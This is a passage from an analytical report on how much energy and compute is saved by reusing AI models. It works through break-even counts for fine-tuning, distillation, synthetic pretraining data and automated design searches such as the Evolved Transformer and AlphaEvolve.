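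These totals include the experiments a laboratory ran while working out its methods. Outsiders who follow a published recipe can skip many of them, though they may need some of their own if their data is unusual. Raza and colleagues give a range of 1 to 500 GPU-hours for fine-tuning Llama 3 models, which comes to about 1.4 to 680 kilowatt-hours at the energy use per GPU-hour of pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model. The top of that range is about an eighth of what Instruct used, but the range is for individual runs, and a project usually makes several.

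### How many fine-tunings equal one pretraining run

Such ratios are easy to misread, as the earlier BERT experiments show. The researchers pretrained BERT themselves to measure pretraining and fine-tuning on the same machine. They tracked energy use with software and corrected the readings with a meter at the wall socket. Pretraining took 368 kilowatt-hours. They then fine-tuned the model on eight datasets, five of which appear in the table. They also distilled it into a smaller model, DistilBERT, and fine-tuned that on the same datasets. The table's last column divides the 188 kilowatt-hours that distillation took by the saving per run.

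| Dataset and task | Fine-tuning BERT (kWh) | Runs that use as much energy as pretraining | Fine-tuning DistilBERT (kWh) | Runs needed to repay distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? (433,000 examples) | 0.938 | 392 | 0.481 | 411 |
| SQuAD v1: questions about a passage (98,000) | 0.537 | 685 | 0.276 | 719 |
| IMDB: film reviews (50,000) | 0.151 | 2,441 | 0.077 | about 2,500 |
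| SST-2: sentiment of short texts (70,000) | 0.081 | 4,540 | 0.042 | about 4,800 |
| RTE: same task as MNLI (6,000) | 0.008 | 45,109 | 0.004 | about 47,000 |

The third column compares the energy of pretraining BERT with the energy of reusing it. The number of reuses needed to offset the pretraining depends on how much energy each reuse saves, which the table's figure of 392 for MNLI does not take into account. Suppose that someone who wanted an MNLI model would otherwise have trained a specialised one from scratch with 5 kilowatt-hours. Using BERT saves about 4 of these, so it takes 91 such projects to offset the pretraining. If the specialised model would have taken 0.5 kilowatt-hours, BERT would never break even. If the alternative were to pretrain BERT again, one project would be enough.

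The ratio can also be higher for a task that favors reuse. Fine-tuning on RTE takes very little energy, yet RTE has the highest ratio in the column. With the same hypothetical 5 kilowatt-hour alternative, RTE would need only 74 projects to break even, fewer than MNLI.

Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training BERT took 1,507 kilowatt-hours, about four times the measured 368. Henderson and colleagues used the older estimate to calculate their hypothetical break-even count of 80 tasks. With the measured figure and the same saving per task, the count would be about 20. But the saving would probably shrink as well, because better hardware and software also reduce the energy needed to train the models that BERT replaces.

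### The DistilBERT calculation

The last column of the table is a real break-even count because it has a baseline, which is fine-tuning BERT instead of DistilBERT. BERT already existed, so the count leaves out the energy used to pretrain it, and the savings only have to make up for the energy used in distillation.

The paper's tables imply that distillation breaks even after 411 fine-tuning runs on MNLI, at a saving of 0.457 kilowatt-hours per run, but its text gives 86 runs for a task like MNLI. To break even after 86, each run would have to save 2.2 kilowatt-hours, more than twice what fine-tuning BERT on MNLI uses in total. Even if fine-tuning DistilBERT took no energy, recovering the energy used for distillation would take 200 runs. The appendix does not explain the discrepancy, and neither do its measurements on a machine with newer A100 chips, where the saving is only 0.146 kilowatt-hours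 per run.

A team that tries 30 settings for each project would reach 411 runs after about 14 projects of that size. With small datasets, it would take many more projects. Distillation makes sense mainly because the smaller model takes less energy to run.

*An Exploratory Literature Study on Sharing and Energy Use of Language Models* (Hort, Grishina and Moonen, 2023) reports fine-tuning times of 2 to 60 GPU-hours for source code models on a set of benchmark tasks. CodeBERT, one of the models it surveys, was trained for 1,320 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. That is about 350 to 10,000 times the fine-tuning times. These ratios are similar to those for BERT and have the same limitation.

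### A study that trained the alternative

Research on atoms and molecules provides the baseline that the BERT experiments lack. In *From Molecules to Materials*, Shoghi, Kolluru and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model called JMP on about 120 million atomic structures, so that others could adapt it to predict particular properties of molecules and materials. They then fine-tuned its larger version, which has about 235 million parameters, on 40 tasks, and trained the same design from scratch on each task for comparison.

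Pretraining took 34,400 GPU-hours, and training from scratch took 3,300 for all the tasks together. The number of times people would have to repeat the whole set of tasks for pretraining to break even varies widely, depending on which of the paper's three figures for fine-tuning they use.

| Source of the fine-tuning figure | Fine-tuning (GPU-hours) | Saving per repeat (GPU-hours) | Break-even count |
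|---|---|---|---|
| Cost analysis: stop once the model is as accurate as the one trained from scratch | 275 | 3,025 | 11 |
| Appendix text: "approximately half" the compute of training from scratch | 1,650 | 1,650 | 21 |
| Appendix table of training times | 3,000 | 300 | 115 |

The middle figure is probably a mistake. The appendix gives a total of 46,400 GPU-hours for all the models, which matches the sum of the entries in the table only if fine-tuning took 3,000. The other two figures can both be right because they measure training to different points. The fine-tuned models caught up with those trained from scratch in 275 GPU-hours. Shoghi and colleagues then used most of the possible saving to keep training until the models stopped improving, and ended with results that were 59% better on average.

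The count of 11 is somewhat optimistic. The runs from scratch continued until a stopping rule ended them, for instance after 50 passes through the data without improvement, while the 275 hours cover only the time the fine-tuned models needed to match them. Someone adapting JMP in practice has no model trained from scratch to compare it with, so they wouldn't know when the adapted model had caught up and they could stop.

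The choice of baseline matters even more. When Shoghi and colleagues trained from scratch, their large design did 8% worse on average than a small one with about 30 million parameters, because it overfitted the smaller datasets. Without JMP, a sensible developer would therefore have trained the small design, which also takes less compute. The paper doesn't report how long training the small design from scratch took, but pretraining the small version of JMP took about a sixth as many GPU-hours as pretraining the large one. If training from scratch scales in the same way, the baseline falls from 3,300 to about 550 GPU-hours. The break-even count then rises from 11 to about 125, and JMP never breaks even if developers fine-tune until the models stop improving.

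The upfront figure is also incomplete. It leaves out the trial pretraining runs in which Shoghi and colleagues compared methods on a smaller dataset, and the quantum-chemistry calculations that produced the training data. Those calculations took about 400 million CPU-hours for the largest of the four datasets, but omitting them is reasonable because the datasets already existed and the calculations would have happened without JMP.

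JMP's advantage is clearer where data is scarce. With only 50 training examples per molecule, the large model trained from scratch made errors about 2.4 to 8 times as large as those of the fine-tuned one. As with Kocmi's Estonian translator, reuse allowed higher accuracy than the same data would otherwise have allowed, a benefit that GPU-hour totals leave out.

### A smaller saving in forest mapping

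More recently, Rizaldy, Fassnacht and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller saving in *Label-Efficient 3D Forest Mapping*. They trained models to pick out individual trees in laser scans of forests. They pretrained a model on unlabelled scans containing about 2.3 billion points, then fine-tuned it for a forest in New Zealand. On a machine with four A100 chips, training from scratch took 44.5 minutes and used 0.58 kilowatt-hours. Fine-tuning to similar accuracy took 35.6 minutes and used 0.46 kilowatt-hours, 21% less energy.

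The energy used for pretraining was not reported, so the number of fine-tunings needed to offset it can only be estimated roughly. Each fine-tuning run saves 0.12 kilowatt-hours. At the power the machine drew during these runs, one day of pretraining would use about 19 kilowatt-hours, which would take about 155 fine-tunings to offset. Pretraining went through the data 1,200 times, and if it took several days, the number of fine-tunings would rise in proportion.

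At equal accuracy, reuse cut compute by 92% for JMP and energy by 21% for the forest model. Neither study involves language, and they differ in almost everything else, so applying either percentage to a large language model would be unwise. The results do show that a fine-tuning run can be much shorter than a pretraining run and still save little compared with the training it replaces.

The forest experiments also show when freezing parameters helps. Rizaldy and colleagues scored the models on mean average precision, from 0 to 100. With every point in the training scans labelled, fine-tuning the whole model scored 77, training only the last layers scored 52, and training from scratch scored 43. With only 0.01% of the labels, about four points per tree, fine-tuning the whole model scored 21, while training only the last layers scored 39. The model trained from scratch found no trees. With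 so few labels, reuse mostly saves people the work of labelling more trees by hand.

### The energy used to share a model

Developers can only adapt models that someone has published. Hort and colleagues looked at 293 publications that used language models for programming tasks and found that 27% shared trained models or similar ready-to-use results. Another 33% shared only source code, so anyone who wants the model has to train it again. The remaining 40% shared neither.

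Sharing a trained model takes very little energy compared with training it. Hort and colleagues give the example of a 5-gigabyte model that takes 678 kilowatt-hours to train, about 5 to store for a year, and 0.033 to download once. After 20,544 downloads, however, the downloads have used more energy than the training did, which the researchers describe as a rebound effect.

Like the BERT ratio, that comparison leaves out what the downloads replaced. If one download in 20,544 replaces a training run of that size, the downloads save as much energy as they use. Hort and colleagues note that people downloaded CodeBERT 1,982,300 times in January 2023 alone. If CodeBERT took as much energy to train and to download as the model in their example, fewer than 100 avoided training runs would save as much energy as all those downloads used, and one more would make up for the original training.

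## Training on text that a larger model has written

Developers usually make a smaller model from a larger one by distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one's behaviour instead of reusing its parameters. They must first run the larger model to produce the training text, and claims that distillation saves energy often omit the energy this uses.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

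At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In probability distillation, which researchers usually call logit-based distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The house was very", and the teacher gives "big" 70%, "large" 25% and "huge" 5%. Ordinary training shows the student only the word the writer chose. The teacher's probabilities also show that "large" would have been a reasonable choice and "huge" an unlikely one.

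The student's parameters are adjusted to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = α × CE(actual token, student) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the actual token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, weighted by the teacher's probability. The weight α sets the balance between learning from the text and learning from the teacher. A temperature T above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more.

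If the student gives the three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the writer used "big", the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.12. With α at 0.5 and T at 1, the loss is 0.41.

The other method uses synthetic data. The teacher writes whole answers, and the student trains on them as if people had written them:

loss = − sum over the answer's tokens of log(student's probability for that token)

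Training on text from a larger model uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, but the larger model supplies the answers. Because this method needs only text, it works even when outsiders can only query the larger model, which is why some companies accuse rivals of copying their models this way.

### An experiment that counted the teacher's energy

The most complete energy measurements come from Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*. They took three pretrained OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and trained each further in three ways. Plain fine-tuning used the answers in existing datasets for following instructions, mathematics and programming. Probability distillation used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 teacher and stored its 100 most likely tokens at each position. Synthetic-data training used new answers that the same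 teacher wrote to the datasets' prompts.

Lambert and Luccioni ran everything on one H100 chip. They measured its power draw every half second, added an estimate for the processor and recorded each stage separately. They did not count cooling or other data-centre overhead. Training stopped when the model improved by no more than a small margin in three checks in a row. The quality score is the student's score as a share of the teacher's, averaged over five tests.

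| Student | Method | Running the teacher (kWh) | Training the student (kWh) | Total (kWh) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 6.30 | 7.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 billion | Probability distillation | 11.00 | 5.20 | 16.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | Synthetic data | 10.60 | 5.35 | 16.65 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 18.45 | 19.50 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | Probability distillation | 11.00 | 16.35 | 28.40 | 0.78 |
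| 7 billion | Synthetic data | 10.60 | 16.60 | 28.25 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 33.15 | 34.60 | 0.99 |
| 13 billion | Probability distillation | 11.00 | 30.05 | 42.50 | 0.82 |
| 13 billion | Synthetic data | 10.60 | 28.65 | 40.70 | 0.85 |

The totals also include 0.7 to 1.5 kilowatt-hours for preparing data and testing the model. For a single student, distillation always took more energy. At the smallest size it took about 2.4 times as much, because running the teacher used about twice as much energy as training the student. The teacher uses the same energy whatever the student's size, so its share of the total is smaller for larger students.

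Training the distilled students did take less energy than plain fine-tuning, because they met the stopping rule after fewer steps. Lambert and Luccioni therefore calculated how many training runs must share one set of teacher outputs before distillation uses less energy overall. As in the DistilBERT calculation, the break-even count is the upfront energy, here for running the teacher, divided by the training energy each run saves.

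For probability distillation this gives about 10 runs at 1 billion parameters, 5 to 6 at 7 billion and 4 at 13 billion. For synthetic data it gives 11, 6 and 2 to 3. (The paper prints the last figure as 23, but 10.6 ÷ 4.5 is 2.4, so a dash has probably gone missing.)

### Whether reuse decides the matter

Lambert and Luccioni conclude that whether distillation is efficient is "primarily a workflow question", because enough reuse can reverse the ranking. Their quality scores do not support this conclusion for the two larger student models.

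If so many runs share the teacher's outputs that its energy per run falls to zero, the distilled 7-billion-parameter models take about 17.5 kilowatt-hours, about 10% less than the plain model's 19.5. But they score 0.78 and 0.79 against its 0.90. The distilled 13-billion-parameter models take 30 to 31.5 kilowatt-hours and score 0.82 and 0.85. The plain 7-billion-parameter model scores higher than either and takes over a third less energy, so it is the better choice for general quality however many runs share the teacher.

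The break-even formula compares only energy, so it does not account for the student model's lower quality. Some of the energy saving may come from that lower quality, since a student that stops improving early uses less electricity and may also have learned less.

The distilled 1-billion-parameter students scored 0.01 and 0.02 higher than the plain one, but they did better on only one of the five tests, which measured conversation. If the scores are effectively tied, sharing the teacher's outputs among more than about 11 runs saves energy, but never more than about 1.1 of the 7 kilowatt-hours that plain fine-tuning takes per run.

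Reusing synthetic data can also help a developer who needs only one skill. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on synthetic data scored 77 on a test of school mathematics, against 74 for the plain model, but 55 against 69 on general knowledge. For a developer who wanted only mathematics, six or more runs on the same synthetic data would produce a slightly better model with less energy.

The plain models used as the baseline also learned partly from text that another model had written. Lambert and Luccioni cite the mathematics dataset to a paper about a "distilled reasoning dataset", which means that a stronger model wrote the solutions. The programming dataset is a collection of chains of thought, which a model probably wrote too. The experiment does not count the energy used to generate this text. On this reading, it compares generating new synthetic data with downloading existing synthetic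 data, and downloading did better. That would fit well with Lambert and Luccioni's advice to publish teacher outputs and reuse them before making new ones.

They also leave out the energy used to train the teacher and give no figure for it. Training the base model of Olmo 3, which is similar in size, used 725 MWh for the chips alone. Offsetting that much energy would take about 345,000 runs at a saving of 2.1 kWh per run, the figure for the 7-billion-parameter student under probability distillation. Counting all of the teacher's training energy this way is right if the teacher was trained only to be distilled, but too strict if it has other uses.

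### When a new teacher is worth training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied that case for pretraining, where the student starts from random parameters. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy to within about 1%. A lower cross-entropy means better prediction of text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so α was zero.

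They approximate the compute as

FLOP ≈ 3 × F(student) × student's tokens + F(teacher) × (student's tokens + 3 × teacher's tokens)

F is the compute a model needs to process one token once, roughly two operations per parameter. Training takes three times as much, which gives the usual six operations per parameter. The term with the teacher's F covers the compute for training the teacher and for running it over the student's training text. Busbridge and colleagues leave out either part when the developer does not have to do that computation.

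In an invented example of how much a teacher can add to the energy used, a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher, with 7 billion parameters, trains on 140 billion.

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²¹ |

Running this teacher takes more than twice as much compute as training the student, even though the teacher only makes predictions. Running a teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. Suppose that plain training would need three times as many tokens to produce an equally good student, and therefore 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer who already has the teacher but runs it again for every student uses 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP each time and never saves compute. Storing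 and reusing the teacher's probabilities saves compute from the second student onward, or from the seventh if the teacher also has to be trained.

Busbridge and colleagues use the fitted formula to replace the invented factor of three with predictions. If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation gives a better student than plain training on the same compute, up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, plain training is at least as good. With unlimited data, a distilled student ends up about as good as its teacher, while plain training keeps improving the model until it reaches the limit for its size. A stronger teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse.

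If the compute budget must cover training a new teacher for one student, training the student without distillation always gives the better model. Busbridge and colleagues say that distillation "may" be more efficient when the teacher will serve several students or do other work, but they don't say how many students that takes.

They also worked out how best to divide a budget that has to cover everything. For comparison, training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

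| Student's parameters | Total budget (FLOP) | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the teacher |
| Up to about 3 billion | Above about 10²⁵ | Evenly between training the student and running the teacher, with much less on training the teacher |
| Above about 10 billion | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the student |
| Above about 10 billion | Above about 10²⁵ | A third each on training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher |

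As the budget grows, the best size for the teacher rises to slightly above the student's and then levels off, because a large teacher takes too much compute to run. Lambert and Luccioni's teacher was 32 times the size of their smallest student. The results for pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning, but a smaller teacher would have reduced the 11 kilowatt-hours.

### Rewriting web pages for pretraining

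Developers now also use synthetic data in pretraining. They discard much of the web as low-quality text, and good text is running short. A model can rewrite poor pages as clear prose, or turn good ones into questions, tables and tutorials. The compute needed for this varies widely, depending mainly on the size of the model that does the rewriting.

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
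|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Small fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million |
| ReWire | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 33 million |

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is the source of these figures, except the one for SYNTH, which comes from its developers and is higher than the paper's 4,000 GPU-hours. At the 1.36 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour of Olmo 3's pretraining, FinePhrase would have taken about 20 MWh and ReWire about 480 MWh. ReWire's total is nearly a third of the 1,515 MWh used for Olmo 3's larger base model. Both totals include the rest of the servers and the data-centre overhead. Generating Olmo 3's own synthetic data took more energy than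 all its final training runs.

Much of this energy seems avoidable. Niklaus and colleagues had models of different sizes rewrite the same web text, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version, mixed half and half with original pages. The average test score was 15.3 with rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter model, 14.8 with rewrites by a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 13.8 with the best unmodified web dataset. The larger models took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time and usually gave worse results. In all four formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested, the mixture beat rewritten text alone.

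A better score for the same amount of training shows a saving in compute only if the compute used for rewriting is also counted. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) includes it. The study used reinforcement learning to teach a 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages clearly without changing their meaning. Training this model and using it to rewrite 72 billion tokens took 727 GPU-hours, compared with 63,360 for the ReWire method. Yu and Xiong then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and scored them on 22 tasks, where 0 meant guessing and 1 meant a perfect result.

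| Training text | Tokens processed in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best 7.2 billion tokens of web text, repeated | 28.8 billion | 0.286 |
| Best 28.8 billion tokens of web text, repeated | 115.2 billion | 0.279 |
| 7.2 billion tokens of web text and 7.2 billion rewritten, repeated | 28.8 billion | 0.297 |

The long run in the middle row took as much compute as the rewriting and the training in the last row together, so the rewriting took about three times as much compute as training the model on the rewritten text. Rewriting with ReWire would have taken more than 200 times as much compute as the training. Yu and Xiong call the long run the strongest possible baseline, but it scored lower than the short run in the top row, which used a quarter of the compute. The extra web text in the long run was of lower quality.

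At this size, rewriting gave a better model than any amount of plain training that Yu and Xiong tried, but the experiment does not show that rewriting saves compute. A 2.8-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. Training it for 50% longer on web text raised its score by 0.002, while adding rewritten text raised it by 0.013 with no extra training. As with Kocmi's translator, the benefit was a quality gain that the same data could not otherwise have provided. More good web text might also have provided it, but Yu and Xiong report that their models trained with rewritten text did better than one whose web text came from a pool four times as large.

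Rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute as models grow. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, rewriting would take about one and a half times as much compute as training, because the model was trained on twice as much rewritten text as the smaller model but took nearly four times as much compute to train.

SYNTH takes the method further by using no web pages in training. According to *It's All Training* (2026), which describes it, models wrote its 80 billion tokens from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles, and the French company Pleias and its partners trained four small models on the result. They divided the 6,145 GPU-hours of generation equally among the four. Including its share, their 600-million-parameter model took 2,379 GPU-hours, of which 843 were for training. Two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary documents took 945 and 1,019 GPU-hours in all.

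Counting training time alone, the SYNTH model saved 102 to 176 GPU-hours, so it would take 35 to 60 such models to make up for generating the text. Even that small saving may be mostly accidental, because all three models trained for the same number of steps. The SYNTH model performed much better, answering 42% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the other two got 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give.

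A comparison with an outside model suggests a much bigger saving. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 4.7 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points higher on open-ended ones, but its developers trained it on at least 80 times as many tokens. At the SYNTH model's training speed, that would take about 67,000 GPU-hours. A single model that avoided such a run would repay the whole SYNTH project, including its experiments, which came to 16,044 GPU-hours. (That total leaves out 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for the models that produced the corpus.)

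There are two reasons to doubt this saving. First, Qwen3-0.6B was trained for a wider range of uses, and the SYNTH model lags well behind it on questions that need broad knowledge of the web. Second, when Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on a 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for the model trained on the best web dataset. They used different tests and much less training, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but the difference shows how much the apparent saving depends on what is measured.

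Datology AI, which sells data curation, says its rewritten dataset BeyondWeb allows training up to 7.7 times faster than open web data. If that held for a whole pretraining run, it would cut training compute by 87%. But the figure leaves out the compute used for rewriting, which has to be subtracted from the saving.

### Teachers that grade the student's own writing

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher then gives its probabilities for each token the student wrote. The loss is usually the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights each token by the student's probability. In the house example, this divergence is 0.16, and most of it comes from "huge", to which the student gave four times the teacher's probability.

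Developers see this as a less compute-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning, which gives one score for a whole answer instead of a correction for every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes its use in DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. It also cites Qwen3's developers, who reported better results than with reinforcement learning for roughly a tenth of the GPU-hours.

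That figure leaves out the teacher's training. In most of these projects, the teachers are copies of the student rather than existing larger models. The developer trains each copy further on one skill by reinforcement learning, then merges the copies by distillation. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. These projects use distillation in addition to reinforcement learning, though it may prevent the loss of skills that happens when a developer trains them one after another.

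When distillation replaces reinforcement learning, the savings again depend on the number of students. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 100 GPU-hours for either the teacher or a student, and distillation takes 10 per student. Training one student by distillation takes 110 GPU-hours, including the teacher's training, compared with 100 by reinforcement learning. For two students, the totals are 120 and 200. If the developer would have trained the teacher anyway, distillation saves compute even with one student.

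Direct comparisons of training time show savings of less than a factor of ten, or none. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) explains that each update takes the same number of passes through a model in both methods, two to make predictions and one to work out adjustments. A larger teacher makes each update take slightly more computation. Any large saving therefore has to come from fewer updates or shorter answers. In one test, with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a combination of the two methods soon took less time per step than plain reinforcement learning, because the student learned the teacher's concise style.

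In the experiments of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), on-policy distillation took about 16 hours on one H100 and reinforcement learning about 14. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports on self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, usually with extra information in its prompt. Adding each of four versions of it to reinforcement learning raised the GPU-hours by 13–19% across twelve settings and lowered the average score from 50 to between 39 and 47.

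A student can also train on the teacher's examples before reinforcement learning, so that it has less left to learn. *RLiD* (2026) is unusual in reporting the teacher's GPU-hours next to the student's. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model, and the students in the paper's table were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They played the household-task text game ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the number puzzle Countdown.

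| Game | Teacher's reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Student without a teacher: GPU-hours (score) | Student after the teacher's examples: GPU-hours (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8.0 | 11–14 (80–86) | 2.1–2.6 (99–100) |
| Sokoban | 2.9 | 3.5–4 (77) | 0.8–2.5 (76) |
| Countdown | 5.8 | 2.7 (58) | 2.6 (70) |

In ALFWorld, distillation saved compute even when all of the teacher's training was counted against a single student, and the student also played much better. In Sokoban, a single student and its teacher together took 3.7 to 5.4 GPU-hours, about the same as a student without a teacher or somewhat more, so distillation saves compute only from the second or third student on. In Countdown, each student saved only 0.1 GPU-hours, so it would take 58 students to make up for the teacher's compute, although each would score 12 points higher. These figures exclude the compute for writing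 the examples and for the student's first round of training on them, which would raise the number of students needed to break even in all three.

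## Searches and model-written code that make later training cheaper

A large computation can also reduce the energy used in later training without passing on any parameters or text. An automated search may find a more efficient model design, or a language model may write faster training code, and every later run that adopts the result uses less energy. The upfront energy use is that of the search, and each later run counts as one reuse.

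### The search that found the Evolved Transformer

The oldest example is the neural architecture search behind Strubell and colleagues' figure of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂. In this kind of search, a program trains many variants of a network and keeps the ones that learn best. Researchers at Google ran the search on a translation task to improve the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. The search tried about 15,000 candidates and dropped more than 13,000 at the first checkpoint, which cut the total training from 3.6 billion steps to 979 million.

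Strubell and colleagues had to estimate the search's emissions from its published description. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues recalculated them in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), using Google's own information about the run. Their co-authors included the researchers who had carried out the search, who knew the details but also had a stake in the result. Strubell contributed suggestions to the paper.

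| Calculation | What it assumes | CO₂ (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues | Full-size model, eight P100 chips, average US data centre | 284 |
| Corrected for the task | Smaller model, batches an eighth of the size, one P100 chip, same data centre | 15.2 |
| Corrected for the site as well | Same task on Google's own TPU v2 chips in Georgia | 3.2 |

The first correction fixes a misunderstanding of how the search worked. To save time, the search tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, but the details were scattered over several parts of the paper describing it. The smaller model reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3 and the smaller batches reduced it by a further factor of eight, so the original estimate was 18.7 times too high. The second correction accounts for better chips and a more efficient data centre. Patterson and colleagues put the total error at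 88 times, but Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate the emissions in an average data centre, so 18.7 is the fairer figure.

Google's actual search used 7.5 megawatt-hours. Newspapers had also reported the search's emissions as those of training a single model, but a developer needs to run such a search only once for many models. Patterson and colleagues compared it to using a supercomputer to design an LED bulb, where nobody would count the computer's total energy use against each bulb sold.

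### What the new design saved

The comparison with light bulbs holds only if enough people use the design. Patterson and colleagues counted one use, Google's chatbot Meena, whose training took 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They estimated that the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes in that run, about 15 times the emissions from the search that found it.

They did not show how they reached 48.5 tonnes. At the emissions rate of Meena's data centre, that is 117 MWh, which would mean the ordinary Transformer needed 50% more energy. Their own translation measurements suggest a smaller difference. The new design reached the same accuracy with 25% less energy on TPU v2 chips, and in 16% less time on TPU v3 chips, the kind that trained Meena. The table applies each figure to Meena.

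| Basis for the saving | Energy with the ordinary design (MWh) | Saving (MWh) | Saving as a multiple of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 48.5 tonnes | 349 | 117 | 16 |
| 25% less energy | 309 | 77 | 10 |
| 16% less time | 276 | 44 | 6 |

In every row, this one reuse saves more energy than the search used, and that would hold as long as the design saved more than about 3%. The evidence for this is stronger than for most claims about reuse, because Google measured the energy of both the search and the later run.

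It still depends on two assumptions. The 7.5 MWh covers only the search that worked, not any trial searches before it. If those added the same proportion of energy as development did for Olmo 3, the total would be about 40 MWh, and the saving on Meena alone in the bottom row would barely offset it. The saving also assumes that Meena's developers would have trained the ordinary design to the same quality. If they had instead stopped after the same 30 days on the same 1,024 chips and accepted a worse chatbot, the new design would have saved no energy.

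The size of the later run matters more than either assumption. Training the translation model took 30 kilowatt-hours with the new design and 40 with the old one. At a saving of 10 kilowatt-hours per run, it would take about 750 such models to save as much energy as the search used, while training one chatbot saved several times that amount.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since used language models for this search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people write a program that scores solutions, and two Gemini models propose changes to existing code. The system runs each changed program, stores its score, and shows the better programs to the models when it asks for the next proposal. It tests new programs on a small scale first and drops the weak ones early, much as the Evolved Transformer search did.

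Two of its results affect computing costs at Google directly.

The first is a rule for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have free processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could run a job. Google tested the formula in a simulator, then deployed it across all its data centres. By Google's measurements, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

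The second is a faster way of dividing up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training. It sped up one important piece of code (a kernel) by 23% and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming Google chip, but Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. Google would have had the better circuit anyway, so the search saved only some engineering time.

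### Does the 1% repay the search?

Google has not disclosed how much energy the AlphaEvolve search used, how much Gemini's training used, or how many training runs have adopted the new code. An order-of-magnitude estimate is possible with some assumptions:

search energy = proposals × (energy to write one + energy to test one)

- The search makes 5,000 proposals. Novikov and colleagues say only that thousands are enough.
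- Writing a proposal takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours, or 50 pages at GPT-3's rate, so all of them take 1 MWh.
- Testing a proposal takes between 1 and 100 chip-hours. Novikov and colleagues say the system can afford about 100 compute-hours per solution, although timing a kernel should take far less.
- A chip-hour takes 1.36 kilowatt-hours, as in Olmo 3's pretraining.
- Training that takes 1% less time uses 1% less energy.

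The search then uses between about 8 and 680 MWh. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh, based on the chip speed and power draw that OpenAI gave them. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model released two months after Google announced AlphaEvolve, is much higher.

| Training run | Energy (MWh) | 1% saving (MWh) | Runs to repay an 8 MWh search | Runs to repay a 680 MWh search |
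|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 13 | 1 | 53 |
| Grok 4 | about 310,000 | 3,100 | 1 | 1 |

If Gemini's training is anywhere near the scale of Grok 4's, the savings from the first run almost certainly exceeded the energy used by the search. A single run of 68,000 MWh would save enough to offset even the more energy-intensive search. Google also trains experimental models, and any that use the same kernel add to the savings.

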